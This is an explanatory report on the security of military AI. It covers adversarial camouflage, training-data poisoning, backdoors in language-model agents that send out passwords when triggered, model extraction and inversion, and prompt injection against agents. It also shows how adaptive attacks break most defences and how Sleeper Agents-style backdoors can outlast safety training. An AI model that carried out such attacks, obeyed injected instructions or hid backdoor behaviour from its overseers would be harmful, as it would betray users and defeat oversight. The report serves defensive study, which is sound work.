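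The error in this attack reinforces itself, because the pattern appears sharper as the drone gets closer. Other systems are built in ways that make a single error less useful to an attacker. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), commercial systems that read road signs commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore fool the model at every moment when it might detect the sign. If an attack works 90 percent of the time and there are 20 such moments, all independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. The real chance would probably be higher because successive video frames look alike, but a success rate measured on single pictures can still greatly overstate how well a vehicle would hide from a system with a memory. Memory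 helps an attacker who wants a false detection, because one success may be enough.

The attacker also has to predict what the machine will do with the error. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of someone who wants a self-driving car to stop and makes its vision model report an obstacle. If the car's software is designed to overtake, the car drives around the false obstacle, and the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes instead. Choi and colleagues treat this as a planning problem and calculate which manipulation, in each state of the car, is most likely to lead to the attacker's goal later on. Their work is at an early stage, and its example is a simplified model of a car. It suggests that to deceive a targeting chain like Maven's, an attacker would need to know how to fool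 the vision model, how the software combines its sources, and what analysts do with a doubtful detection.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning takes place before the model is in use. An attacker who controls part of the training data can influence what the model learns. The attacker may simply want a worse model, but a backdoor is more useful. To plant one in a vehicle detector, the attacker adds a small printed patch to some of the training pictures and changes the labels in those pictures to "truck", so the model learns to associate the patch with trucks. If the attack works, the model performs normally in tests with clean pictures but labels a tank as a truck when the attacker fixes the same patch to it.

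An attacker can sometimes corrupt a model's training data without breaking into a database. Lohn points out that developers often start from public data, which an attacker can alter at the source. An attacker can also create misleading examples for the model to learn from. Someone who plans to release a malicious program can first release a harmless one that resembles it, so that an antivirus model learns to treat such programs as safe. An army could try something similar by changing how it paints or parks vehicles that it expects an enemy to photograph.

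Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor about equally well in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained the larger models on more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models process), so the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker must control as a percentage, which made very large models look safe, because even a small percentage of their training text is an enormous amount. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share at 0.00016 percent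 of the dataset, which for the largest model would be around 400,000 tokens out of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task.

The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, as TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* describes. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Teaching a model to leave one army's units out of otherwise good intelligence summaries would be harder, and the experiment doesn't establish how many documents that would take. The experiment also didn't cover the much larger models now in use.

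An experiment with military images at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, gave a far less alarming result. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, and poisoned between 20 and 40 percent of the training images with a patch and false labels. At 20 percent, the patch produced the intended error at most a tenth of the time. At 40 percent, the best attack worked 52 percent of the time, but the detector's F1 score on clean images, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 94 to about 72, a drop that any competent test would have revealed. The models also mistook clean vehicles for trucks about as often as they did patched ones, so the false labels may have caused more of the errors than the patch did.

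The two results are closer than the figures of 0.00016 and 40 percent make them look. Twenty percent of the Dutch training set is fewer than 300 images, and 40 percent is fewer than 600. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share for vision models too, a similar number might go unnoticed in a dataset of a million images. This is too uncertain to rely on, because recognising vehicles and generating text are different tasks, and Liezenga and colleagues call for larger military datasets to settle the matter. They also note that researchers have developed much stealthier poisoning attacks on models that label a whole image. If those attacks worked on detectors, which also locate each object, the risk would be greater.

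### What a model gives away

An enemy who captures a drone may get the complete model it carries. An attacker targeting a hosted model has to learn from its outputs, and the simplest aim is model extraction, which means building a copy. If a linear model returns exact scores, the attacker can recover it completely. For a model that takes 10,000-pixel images, one completely black image reveals any constant in the formula, and 10,000 more images, each with a single bright pixel, reveal the weights. A neural network can't be recovered this simply, so the attacker records many inputs and outputs and trains a new model to imitate them. Lohn writes that a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough to work out how a model behaves. The attacker can then practise evasion on the copy in private.

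Membership inference is a narrower attack that estimates whether a particular example was in the training data. Models are often more confident about examples they have trained on. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives more than 99 percent confidence to 60 percent of its training images but to only 20 percent of similar new ones. A result above 99 percent then triples the odds that an image was in the training set, so an attacker who began with an even chance would now put it at 75 percent. In Lohn's example, the secret is a patient's medical history. For an intelligence agency, it might be that the agency has a photograph of a certain radar. Knowing this could lead the radar's owner to the satellite or spy that took the photograph.

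In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what a category looks like. The attacker starts with a random image, makes many small changes, and keeps those that raise the model's score for, say, one person's face. Lohn compares this to a police artist building up a sketch. The result is often hard to interpret, which makes it difficult for a military to judge how much a model would reveal.

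The US Military Academy at West Point sponsored an automated test for this. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, attack a model repeatedly and score the reconstructed images in four ways:

- whether a separate model, trained on other data, assigns them to the right category
- whether automatic captions of the images give the category away
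- whether a model that relates images to words picks the right name for the category
- how well a copy trained partly on the images does on the original training data

The risk score is the average of the four values. A score below 55 percent counts as low, and one above 65 percent counts as high. On a set of ten everyday categories, such as animals and vehicles, the model's design made a large difference. Under the same attack, one common design scored 69 percent and another scored 56 percent.

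On five categories of military vehicle, the score was only 41 percent. It rose to 46 percent when the researchers tuned their tools with the real training images, which an enemy would not normally have. Both scores fall in the low band, and the average overstates the attack's success. In the first trial, the separate model recognised all the reconstructed images, but the other three measures were between 15 and 26 percent, and guessing among five categories would give about 20. So the attack revealed very little that a person could use. But the target model was only about 70 percent accurate on new images. Shumaker and colleagues think this is partly why it leaked so little, so a more accurate military model might leak more.

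### Why a language model may obey a document

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's question and a web page or report that the software has retrieved. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) attributes prompt injection to this mixing of instructions and data. A well-written database program keeps the two apart, so a customer can't delete records by typing a command in the surname box. A language model has no such separation and works out each new word from everything in the sequence. Developers can mark where a document begins and train the model to disregard orders inside it. This usually works, but clever wording can sometimes overcome the training because the software doesn't enforce it as a rule. A model also can't ignore every instruction in a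 document, because users ask it to summarise orders and work through manuals.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants a sentence in material that the assistant will later retrieve, which causes it to downgrade a serious incident instead of passing it to an analyst. The attacker hasn't stolen a password or changed a server, so a search for intruders would find none. Restricting the assistant to trusted sources is harder for an intelligence agency than for a company, because the agency's work consists largely of reading what its opponents write.

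If a model only produces text, a planted instruction can make it give a misleading answer, which a careful reader may notice. An agent can act on the instruction. Suppose an agent reads suppliers' emails and has permission to look up delivery schedules and send replies. A hidden instruction in an email could lead it to send a schedule to the wrong address. Each step is within the agent's permissions, so a system that checks only permissions would not stop it. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it.

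*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, reports the largest recent public test of such attacks. In a competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to change an agent's behaviour without its user noticing. The agents were built on 13 leading models and used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker can reuse them.

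Newer models have replaced the ones in the competition, and the exact rates will have changed. The spread between models is encouraging because it means developers can do something about the problem. But a success rate of half a percent per attempt isn't safe against an attacker who can keep trying. If 200 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a foreign attacker may never learn which ones failed, so that figure is only a guide. Even so, the same low rate is a greater risk for an agent that reads a million intercepted messages than for one that reads ten emails a day.

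### Secrets assembled from unclassified facts

A model can also expose secrets that nobody put into it, by combining information that is not secret. For example, an army might publish a contract for cold-weather fuel, a change in a port's opening hours and a notice cancelling leave in one brigade. Together, these may show where the brigade is going and when, which is secret. This problem is much older than AI. The 2009 US executive order on classified information lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional connection that needs protection.

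Language models could make it much easier to find combinations of documents that reveal more than any one of them does alone. An analyst with enough time could always find such a combination, but a language model with a search tool can look for one in minutes, for anyone who asks. The traditional safeguard is a person who reviews documents one at a time, and who can therefore miss what they reveal together. A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three, which is too many for any office to check.

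An enemy could use its own model to derive secrets from published material, without attacking the army's model. The army's own staff could also reveal secrets by accident. Someone on an unclassified network might ask for a summary of a brigade's recent activity and receive an answer that ought to be secret, on a system without the protection for it. Access controls on the documents would not prevent this, because none of the documents searched was classified. The model might not flag the answer as sensitive either, since its sensitivity depends on what the enemy already knows.

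It is hard to say how often this happens or would happen, so the concern rests more on how such tools work than on experience. A language model may join unrelated facts into a convincing but false story, so its output could mislead an enemy as readily as help one. The concern is strongest where one model can search the records of many offices, because that access also makes the model useful.

### Do real attackers bother?

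*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises a July 2022 meeting of experts from industry, universities and government, convened by Georgetown's CSET and a Stanford programme. Attacks on machine learning had mostly occurred in research settings, though there was some evidence that hackers had exploited such weaknesses in practice. The participants expected more attacks wherever there was money to be made or a strategic advantage for a state to gain. Publicly confirmed attacks on military models remain few, even counting the Russian claim about Ukraine's Hornet drone.

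Sceptics offer the plausible explanation that attackers prefer simpler means. A net or a smoke screen hides a tank from both a vision model and a human observer, whereas a strange pattern on the roof may attract an analyst's attention. Several of the experiments offer some support for this explanation. In Woo and Lee's test, a random pattern had much of the effect of the optimised one. Xie and colleagues also tried an umbrella printed with just a picture of the person. It scored 36 percent on their main laboratory measure, against 54 percent for the best design, although it did far worse than their design when the person and the place were new. Secrets can also be stolen by simpler means. The list of targets that Russian drones in Ukraine were looking for was in unencrypted storage, so nobody needed model inversion to learn it. Musser and colleagues accept that ordinary software already has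 many flaws that attackers readily exploit, but argue that this is no reason to put off work on the newer ones.

The public record would look about the same if such attacks were common and well hidden or if hardly anyone had tried them. An army would not announce that its targeting system had failed, and it might well mistake an error caused by an enemy for an ordinary one. Secrecy is the usual explanation for the lack of public cases. It is a good reason not to be reassured, but it is not evidence that attacks are taking place.

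It is more useful to compare each attack with the same attacker's other options. Netting is an alternative to patterned camouflage, which is most attractive against drones that choose a target with no person watching. Poisoning takes patience and early access, which would suit an intelligence service better than a front-line unit, and it might stay hidden for years. The sceptics' objection hardly applies to prompt injection, which is the simpler option for many attackers because it requires only a sentence where the model will read it, without special equipment or a copy of the model.

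## Why is a trained model hard to repair once it is in use?

Suppose the map software on a drone crashes whenever a place name has more than 64 characters. An engineer reproduces the crash by typing in a long name and traces it to a line of code that reserves too little memory. She corrects the line, tests that part of the program and sends out a new version, which removes the bug from every drone that installs it.

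Now suppose the drone's vision model labels a tank as a truck whenever a certain printed sheet lies on the tank's roof. The engineer follows the same steps, but each is harder.

| Step | Crash in the map software | Error in the vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce it | Type in a long name | Film the sheet from many angles and in different light, because the error may come and go |
| Find the cause | One line of code | No single line or parameter; the same parameters also produce the right answers |
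| Correct it | Rewrite the line | Add pictures of the sheet to the training data and train again |
| Check the correction | Test the part that changed | Test everything, because retraining can change any output |
| What the correction covers | Every name that is too long | That sheet, and perhaps others like it |

Repairing a model can reduce its accuracy and still leave it vulnerable. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a CSET policy brief, describes the winning entry in a competition to protect image classifiers against subtle noise patterns. The entry needed extra training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79 to 62 percent, and the noise still fooled it more than half the time. Fixing one weakness can also worsen another. Lohn and Hoffman warn that a defence against hiding a tank in an image may make it easier to alter an image to show a tank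 where there is none.

Developers may also decide that a correction isn't worth the price. OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but left it in place because the company did not consider the bug critical. Correcting the dataset and retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

Conventional computer systems can also be hard to repair. Fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in computer processors, took a long time to arrive and made computers slower. Some weaknesses in AI systems, meanwhile, are ordinary bugs in the code that runs the model, and engineers can patch those in the usual way.

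### Why there is always another weak spot

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why attacks can still be found after a model is retrained. Its experiments mainly use CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can change in 3,072 independent directions. Real photographs of one category, such as cats, vary in only about 20 of these directions, but the pictures that an ordinary neural network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060. Most of those pictures look like noise to a person.

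The pictures that the network would label as cats are therefore spread through nearly the whole space of possible pictures, so any photograph of a dog or a truck is close to one of them. Adding a few thousand deceptive pictures to the training data corrects the network's answers for those pictures and similar ones, but leaves a vast number of other deceptive pictures that it still misclassifies.

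Salvatore and colleagues tested this explanation on 18 networks. As it predicts, networks whose categories spread in fewer directions withstood attacks better, but even the most robust had categories far broader than a person's. This result is a correlation, and the team showed that breadth causes the weakness in a simplified mathematical model but not in the networks themselves. The explanation does fit engineers' long experience of blocking one attack and then meeting another.

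### Training on the worst nearby inputs

The best-tested way to make a model harder to fool is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it as one search inside another. For each training example x with the correct answer y, the inner search looks for the change d that causes the largest error, just as an evasion attack does. The outer search adjusts the model's parameters to make that worst error small:

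minimise, over the parameters, the average of [ the largest error(model(x + d), y) for any d that changes no pixel by more than e ]

A program alters each picture, usually in ten small steps, to fool the partly trained model. It then trains the model on the altered pictures and repeats the process on the new version. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each round of training therefore takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

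Adversarial training works up to a point. An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested got 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures right, but none of them once an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the scores of 186 models with adversarial training, and the best got 75.3 percent right under the same kind of attack. On ImageNet, a harder test with larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the best model got 62.1 percent right when the attacker could change each value by up to 4 steps. The leaderboard behind these figures has no model newer than 2024, so later models may have done better.

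Adversarial training lowers accuracy on pictures that nobody has tampered with. The leading robust ImageNet model scored 78.8 percent on those, against 91 percent for the best ordinary model, but the two models also differ in design. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the average loss was 8.5 points. If a military model lost as much, an army would accept about 85 extra mistakes per 1,000 images in routine use, in exchange for protection against an attack that might never come.

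More computing power won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained models of many sizes on the CIFAR-10 image set and projected the trend. They estimate that accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90 percent, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top AI chips of 2024. People also scored about 90 percent in their small study because some of the attacked images no longer looked like their labels, so the last 10 percent is partly a fault in the test.

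These test scores cover faint changes to every pixel, whereas an enemy is more likely to put a bold pattern on part of a vehicle. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. An engineer can train on bold patterns instead, but has to guess which kind the enemy will use. Hardening a model can also make it worse at keeping up with a changing threat. CSET gives the example of an antivirus model that becomes harder to deceive but less able to recognise new malicious programs.

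The two leading models got part of their robustness from *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that engineers can add after training, so it may be useful as a retrofit. It filters out small variations in the signals inside a finished network. On a small network that already had some robustness, it raised accuracy under attack slightly, from 51.6 percent to between 53.6 and 55.3 percent, even when the attack took the filter into account. It barely affected ordinary accuracy, which gains in robustness usually reduce.

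### A mathematical guarantee

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove such a guarantee for a different method. Their program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise of strength σ to each, has the classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. If a share p of the noisy copies get that label, no change to the picture smaller than this radius can alter the answer:

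radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, where each colour value ranges from 0 to 1.

The proof is based on the worst possible classifier. Changing the picture by r shifts all the noisy copies by r. This does the most damage when the classifier's boundary is perpendicular to the shift, in which case the winning label's share drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The share stays above one half, so the label still wins, as long as r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from σ and p alone.

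With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover even that change. To cover it at the same noise strength, the classifier would have to give the same label to about 99.97 percent of the noisy copies. A printed sheet that fills 1,000 pixels of the image and changes each colour value by half the scale makes a change of about 27, more than 40 times the radius.

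Stronger noise extends the guaranteed radius, but it also hides details the classifier needs. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a classifier built for light noise (σ = 0.25) had an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent, and 49 percent of pictures had a guaranteed correct answer at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy was 44 percent, and only 12 percent of pictures had a guaranteed correct answer at a radius of 3.

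*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that guaranteed radii, the largest changes to a picture that the guarantee covers, are still typically smaller than changes a person can't see. The method also has to run the model many times for each picture, which is a heavy load for a small computer on a drone. Its advantage is that the guarantee still holds when somebody invents a new attack.

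### Defences that broke

Most other defences have failed once somebody designed an attack specifically for them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven of them disrupted the calculation attackers use to find a harmful change, for example with a processing step that gave the calculation no direction to follow, but the harmful changes still existed. By substituting an approximation for that step, or averaging over random ones, the team defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. Four were left with an accuracy of zero under attack. The standard form of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on disrupting the calculation, and the claims made for it held up.

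Researchers then began to test their own defences against attacks adapted to them, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen newer defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that such attacks "cannot be automated".

Language models repeated the pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against prompt injection or against users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules. Most of the developers had reported success rates near zero for attackers, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues chose a method to suit each defence:

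- calculating promising changes from the model's internal workings
- training a second language model to write attacks, with a reward for success
- having a language model rewrite the best attacks over many generations
- a competition with more than 500 people

Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Fixed attacks beat it about 1 percent of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95 percent. Against a model specially trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. The best of four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, still missed 71 percent. On a subset of the tests, the rewriting method succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human competitors collectively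 succeeded every time.

These tests favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and in some cases could see how the detector scored each attempt. Someone who plants a sentence in a document for a foreign intelligence agency to read gets no such feedback, although they could rehearse on a similar system. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller effect on one small model. Averaged across defences, the best fixed attack on each succeeded 21.7 percent of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8 percent. Nasr and colleagues still regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

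Attackers no longer need much human skill either. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, 16 agents worked together on each attack, sharing notes and scores. In each of 100 invented scenarios, they tried to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target model resisted the attack.

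| Model under attack | Weakest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Two other open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also resisted the strongest attacker in only 1 percent of scenarios. That matters to armed forces because they can run open-weight models on their own hardware, without a supplier's servers. The actions in the test were harmless, so a model might have refused more often if they had looked dangerous. Google had also switched off its protections outside the model.

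Gemini 3.6 Flash was the weakest attacker and Gemini 4 Argon the strongest. As the defender, Argon withstood Flash in every scenario but failed in 13 of 100 when the attacker was also Argon. A fielded model can therefore become less secure as attackers get better tools, even if its parameters stay the same. A test result from the year of purchase is weak evidence of the model's security five years later.

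Safeguards around a model can be easier to add than a repair to the model itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for keeping a secret against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

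### Why backdoors can survive more training

An army that suspects a backdoor in a model might train it further on clean data in the hope of removing it. But clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they wear the backdoor down only as a side effect. For one small training step, approximately:

new backdoor error = old backdoor error − step size × overlap

A low backdoor error means the backdoor works well. The overlap measures how much the adjustment that helps with the clean task also helps the backdoor. Clean training erodes the backdoor if the overlap is negative, leaves it in place if the overlap is close to zero, and strengthens it if the overlap is positive.

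Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied whether a backdoor survives further training in agents that fix software. A short comment in a program triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of passwords to an attacker. At first the backdoor worked every time. After 3,000 steps of clean training, it worked 8 percent of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20 percent in one with 7 billion and 7 percent in one with 30 billion. Further training that rewarded the agents for solving real problems hardly changed those figures.

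The team then acted as the attacker and prepared the backdoor to survive by making it stronger and increasing the overlap with clean training, without using the developer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor now worked 74 percent of the time after clean training and 76 percent after the further stage. The agents never sent the file in 100 tests without the trigger, so testers would have found nothing wrong in a normal trial. The agents were weak, though, and the 7-billion-parameter models solved only 9 percent of a standard set of software problems.

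Attempts to train backdoors out of models have had mixed results. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they couldn't establish why. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys experiments in which one round of renewed safety training almost disabled backdoors with short triggers, but those with longer triggers survived several rounds. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which training against unsafe behaviour sometimes made the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better.

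An attacker can also plant a backdoor that appears only after the buyer trains the model further. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) does this with vision encoders, the reusable part of a vision model that turns a picture into numbers. The attacker suppresses the backdoor before releasing the encoder, so an inspector may find nothing on delivery. Adapting the encoder to a new task then activates the backdoor. The safest remedy is to train a new model from scratch, but that works only if the engineers know which data or supplier to avoid.

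### What makes it harder in the field

A corrected model still has to reach the devices. If a drone has no radio link, like the Russian ones in Ukraine, somebody has to connect a cable to it. During a recall, some drones have the corrected model and others don't, and a commander may not know which ones the enemy can still fool.

Repair is even harder if an enemy has captured a copy of the model. A retrained model usually shares most of its data and design with the old one, so attacks that the enemy develops on the captured copy may still work on the new model. With ordinary software, an enemy can still study the bug in an old copy, but a patch stops it from working on updated machines.

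Kurakin and colleagues provide some evidence from language models. They gave attacking agents notes on strategies that had beaten an older version of Gemini. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, the target resisted attack in 73 percent of scenarios when the attacker had the notes, down from 91 percent without them. The strongest attacker gained almost nothing from old notes. But when it could record each new success and use it in later scenarios, the target resisted in 5 percent of scenarios instead of 35 percent. If vision models behave similarly, an enemy who fools one vehicle detector will find the next one easier to fool.

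A repaired model also has to be tested again, because results from the old version don't carry over. Two versions of a model can each be right on 95 percent of images and still disagree on as many as 10 percent, if they make their mistakes on different images. The new version might recognise the tank under the printed sheet but start missing tanks in snow. A thorough trial must therefore cover ordinary performance as well as resistance to attack, and approval rules may add to the delay. In a war, a commander could reasonably prefer a model with a known weakness to an untested new one.

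### Who should hear about a flaw?

Over about 40 years, security researchers have worked out a routine for handling flaws in ordinary software. Whoever finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately, which gives the vendor time to write a patch. Users learn of the flaw when they can protect themselves.

Lohn and Hoffman argue that waiting for a fix before disclosing a flaw suits models poorly, because the vendor may never have a complete one. In the meantime, users go on relying on the model without knowing the risk. They point to a British policy under which the government doesn't disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one of many flaws achieves nothing. The same reasoning could keep users from learning about flaws in most machine learning models.

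Proponents of wider disclosure would tell users and their security teams about a model's flaw, as well as the vendor. Even if nobody can correct the flaw, users can add a second sensor, check certain results by hand or stop using the model for some tasks. They compare using a flawed model to running a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports, where the user takes on the risk.

Security teams also find it harder to work out who is affected by a flaw in a model than by one in ordinary software. With ordinary software, a team can normally look up which version each computer runs and check a patch's digital fingerprint to confirm that it is genuine. But if units adapt a model to their own data, each copy is slightly different, so a flaw may exist in only some copies and one patch may not suit them all. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want researchers to publish working attacks more often,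 so that each team can try them on its own model.

They thought this fairly safe in 2022 because attacks on models were unreliable outside the laboratory. That reasoning still applies somewhat to camouflage, but much less to prompt injection. Armed forces have a further difficulty with warnings, because one that reaches every unit using a model may also reach the enemy, while a classified one won't reach civilian users of the same commercial model.

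### Hosted models are easier to replace

A hosted model avoids much of this difficulty because engineers can replace it for every user at once, even if they haven't found the fault. An enemy can then no longer attack the old version through the service, and may never have had a copy to practise on.

Customers who could switch to newer versions of Google's models became much safer without anyone repairing the old ones. Against the strongest attacker in Kurakin and colleagues' test, given 150 attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3 percent of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34 percent. Gemini 4 Argon reached 87 percent, but it belongs to a different line of models, so better security training may not explain the whole difference. Attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent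 Gemini models. Even so, none of these models is secure against a determined attacker.

Replacing a model can't recover training data that an outsider has already extracted, and it won't remove a backdoor if the new model comes from the same poisoned data or the same compromised base model. Staff may also have built agents and working habits around the old model's behaviour, and they have to test those again. An army also needs another supplier, as the dispute over Claude showed.

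Edge models also differ in how hard they are to repair. A reconnaissance drone that returns to base can receive a new model between flights if it has a port for one. A strike drone flies only once, so an army that uses them up quickly can put the corrected model in the next production batch and may never need to retrofit the old stock. Models are hardest to repair on devices that stay in service for years, rarely return to a workshop and may fall into enemy hands, such as sensors left in the field or missiles in storage. The early-security argument's claim about the cost of repair is strongest for these devices.

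## What does the insecurity of the Internet of Things show?

Home cameras and internet routers also stay in service for years and rarely go back to a workshop. Manufacturers sold them in huge numbers before securing them, and supporters of the early-security argument cite the result as a warning. These products belong to the Internet of Things, which consists of devices that connect to the internet and interact with the physical world. A smart thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, sends the reading over a network and switches on the heating. Definitions differ on borderline devices such as smartphones. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2017), an audit of how the Department of Defense manages such devices, includes smartphones. The US Congress left them out of the *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* on the grounds that people already know how to secure them.

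### Why manufacturers sold insecure devices

A shopper comparing two cameras can judge price and picture quality, but can't tell whether the manufacturer gave every unit the same password. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain that buyers who can't recognise quality won't pay extra for it, so sellers who provide it lose money and the average product gets worse.

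Margins on cheap electronics are thin, which leaves little to spend on security, which customers can't see. Suppose, using invented figures, that a manufacturer earns $2 on a $30 camera and that five years of security updates would cost $1 per camera. The updates would halve the profit without increasing sales.

Even buyers who could judge a device's security might not pay extra for it, because a hijacked camera usually keeps working and the traffic it sends harms someone else. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer pays for that harm, so better information for buyers would solve only part of the problem. Department of Defense officials told GAO that manufacturers had little incentive to design security into their products.

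Many devices were also hard to secure. Small ones had too little computing power for some protections. Manufacturers often shipped devices with old software that attackers could exploit from the first day of use. Some devices could not accept updates, and others stayed in use after the updates stopped. One part of the department calls these "zombie" devices.

### How Mirai spread

In August 2016, criminals began to exploit these weaknesses on a large scale with a program called Mirai. It joined infected devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that an operator controls remotely. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed its growth, partly by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for its probes, which had a recognisable signature. The program spread in four steps:

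1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins.
2. When it found one, it tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62 common usernames and passwords, many of them factory settings.
3. If a login worked, it sent the address and the login to the attackers' server.
4. A second program logged in and installed Mirai, and the new device started searching too.

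If every login on the list was equally likely to be tried, a visit to a camera that accepted only one of them had about a one-in-six chance of success (10 ÷ 62). That was enough for Mirai to spread quickly, because thousands of devices were searching at once. It infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in 20 hours. In September it controlled between 200,000 and 300,000, mainly cameras, video recorders and routers. Restarting a device removed the program but didn't change the password, so the device could be infected again.

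The operators used the botnet to overwhelm targets with traffic. On 21 September 2016 it sent 623 gigabits per second to the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, about twice the largest attack that a victim had publicly disclosed before then. If 200,000 devices took part, each sent about 3 megabits per second on average, less than many video streams use, so their owners might not have noticed.

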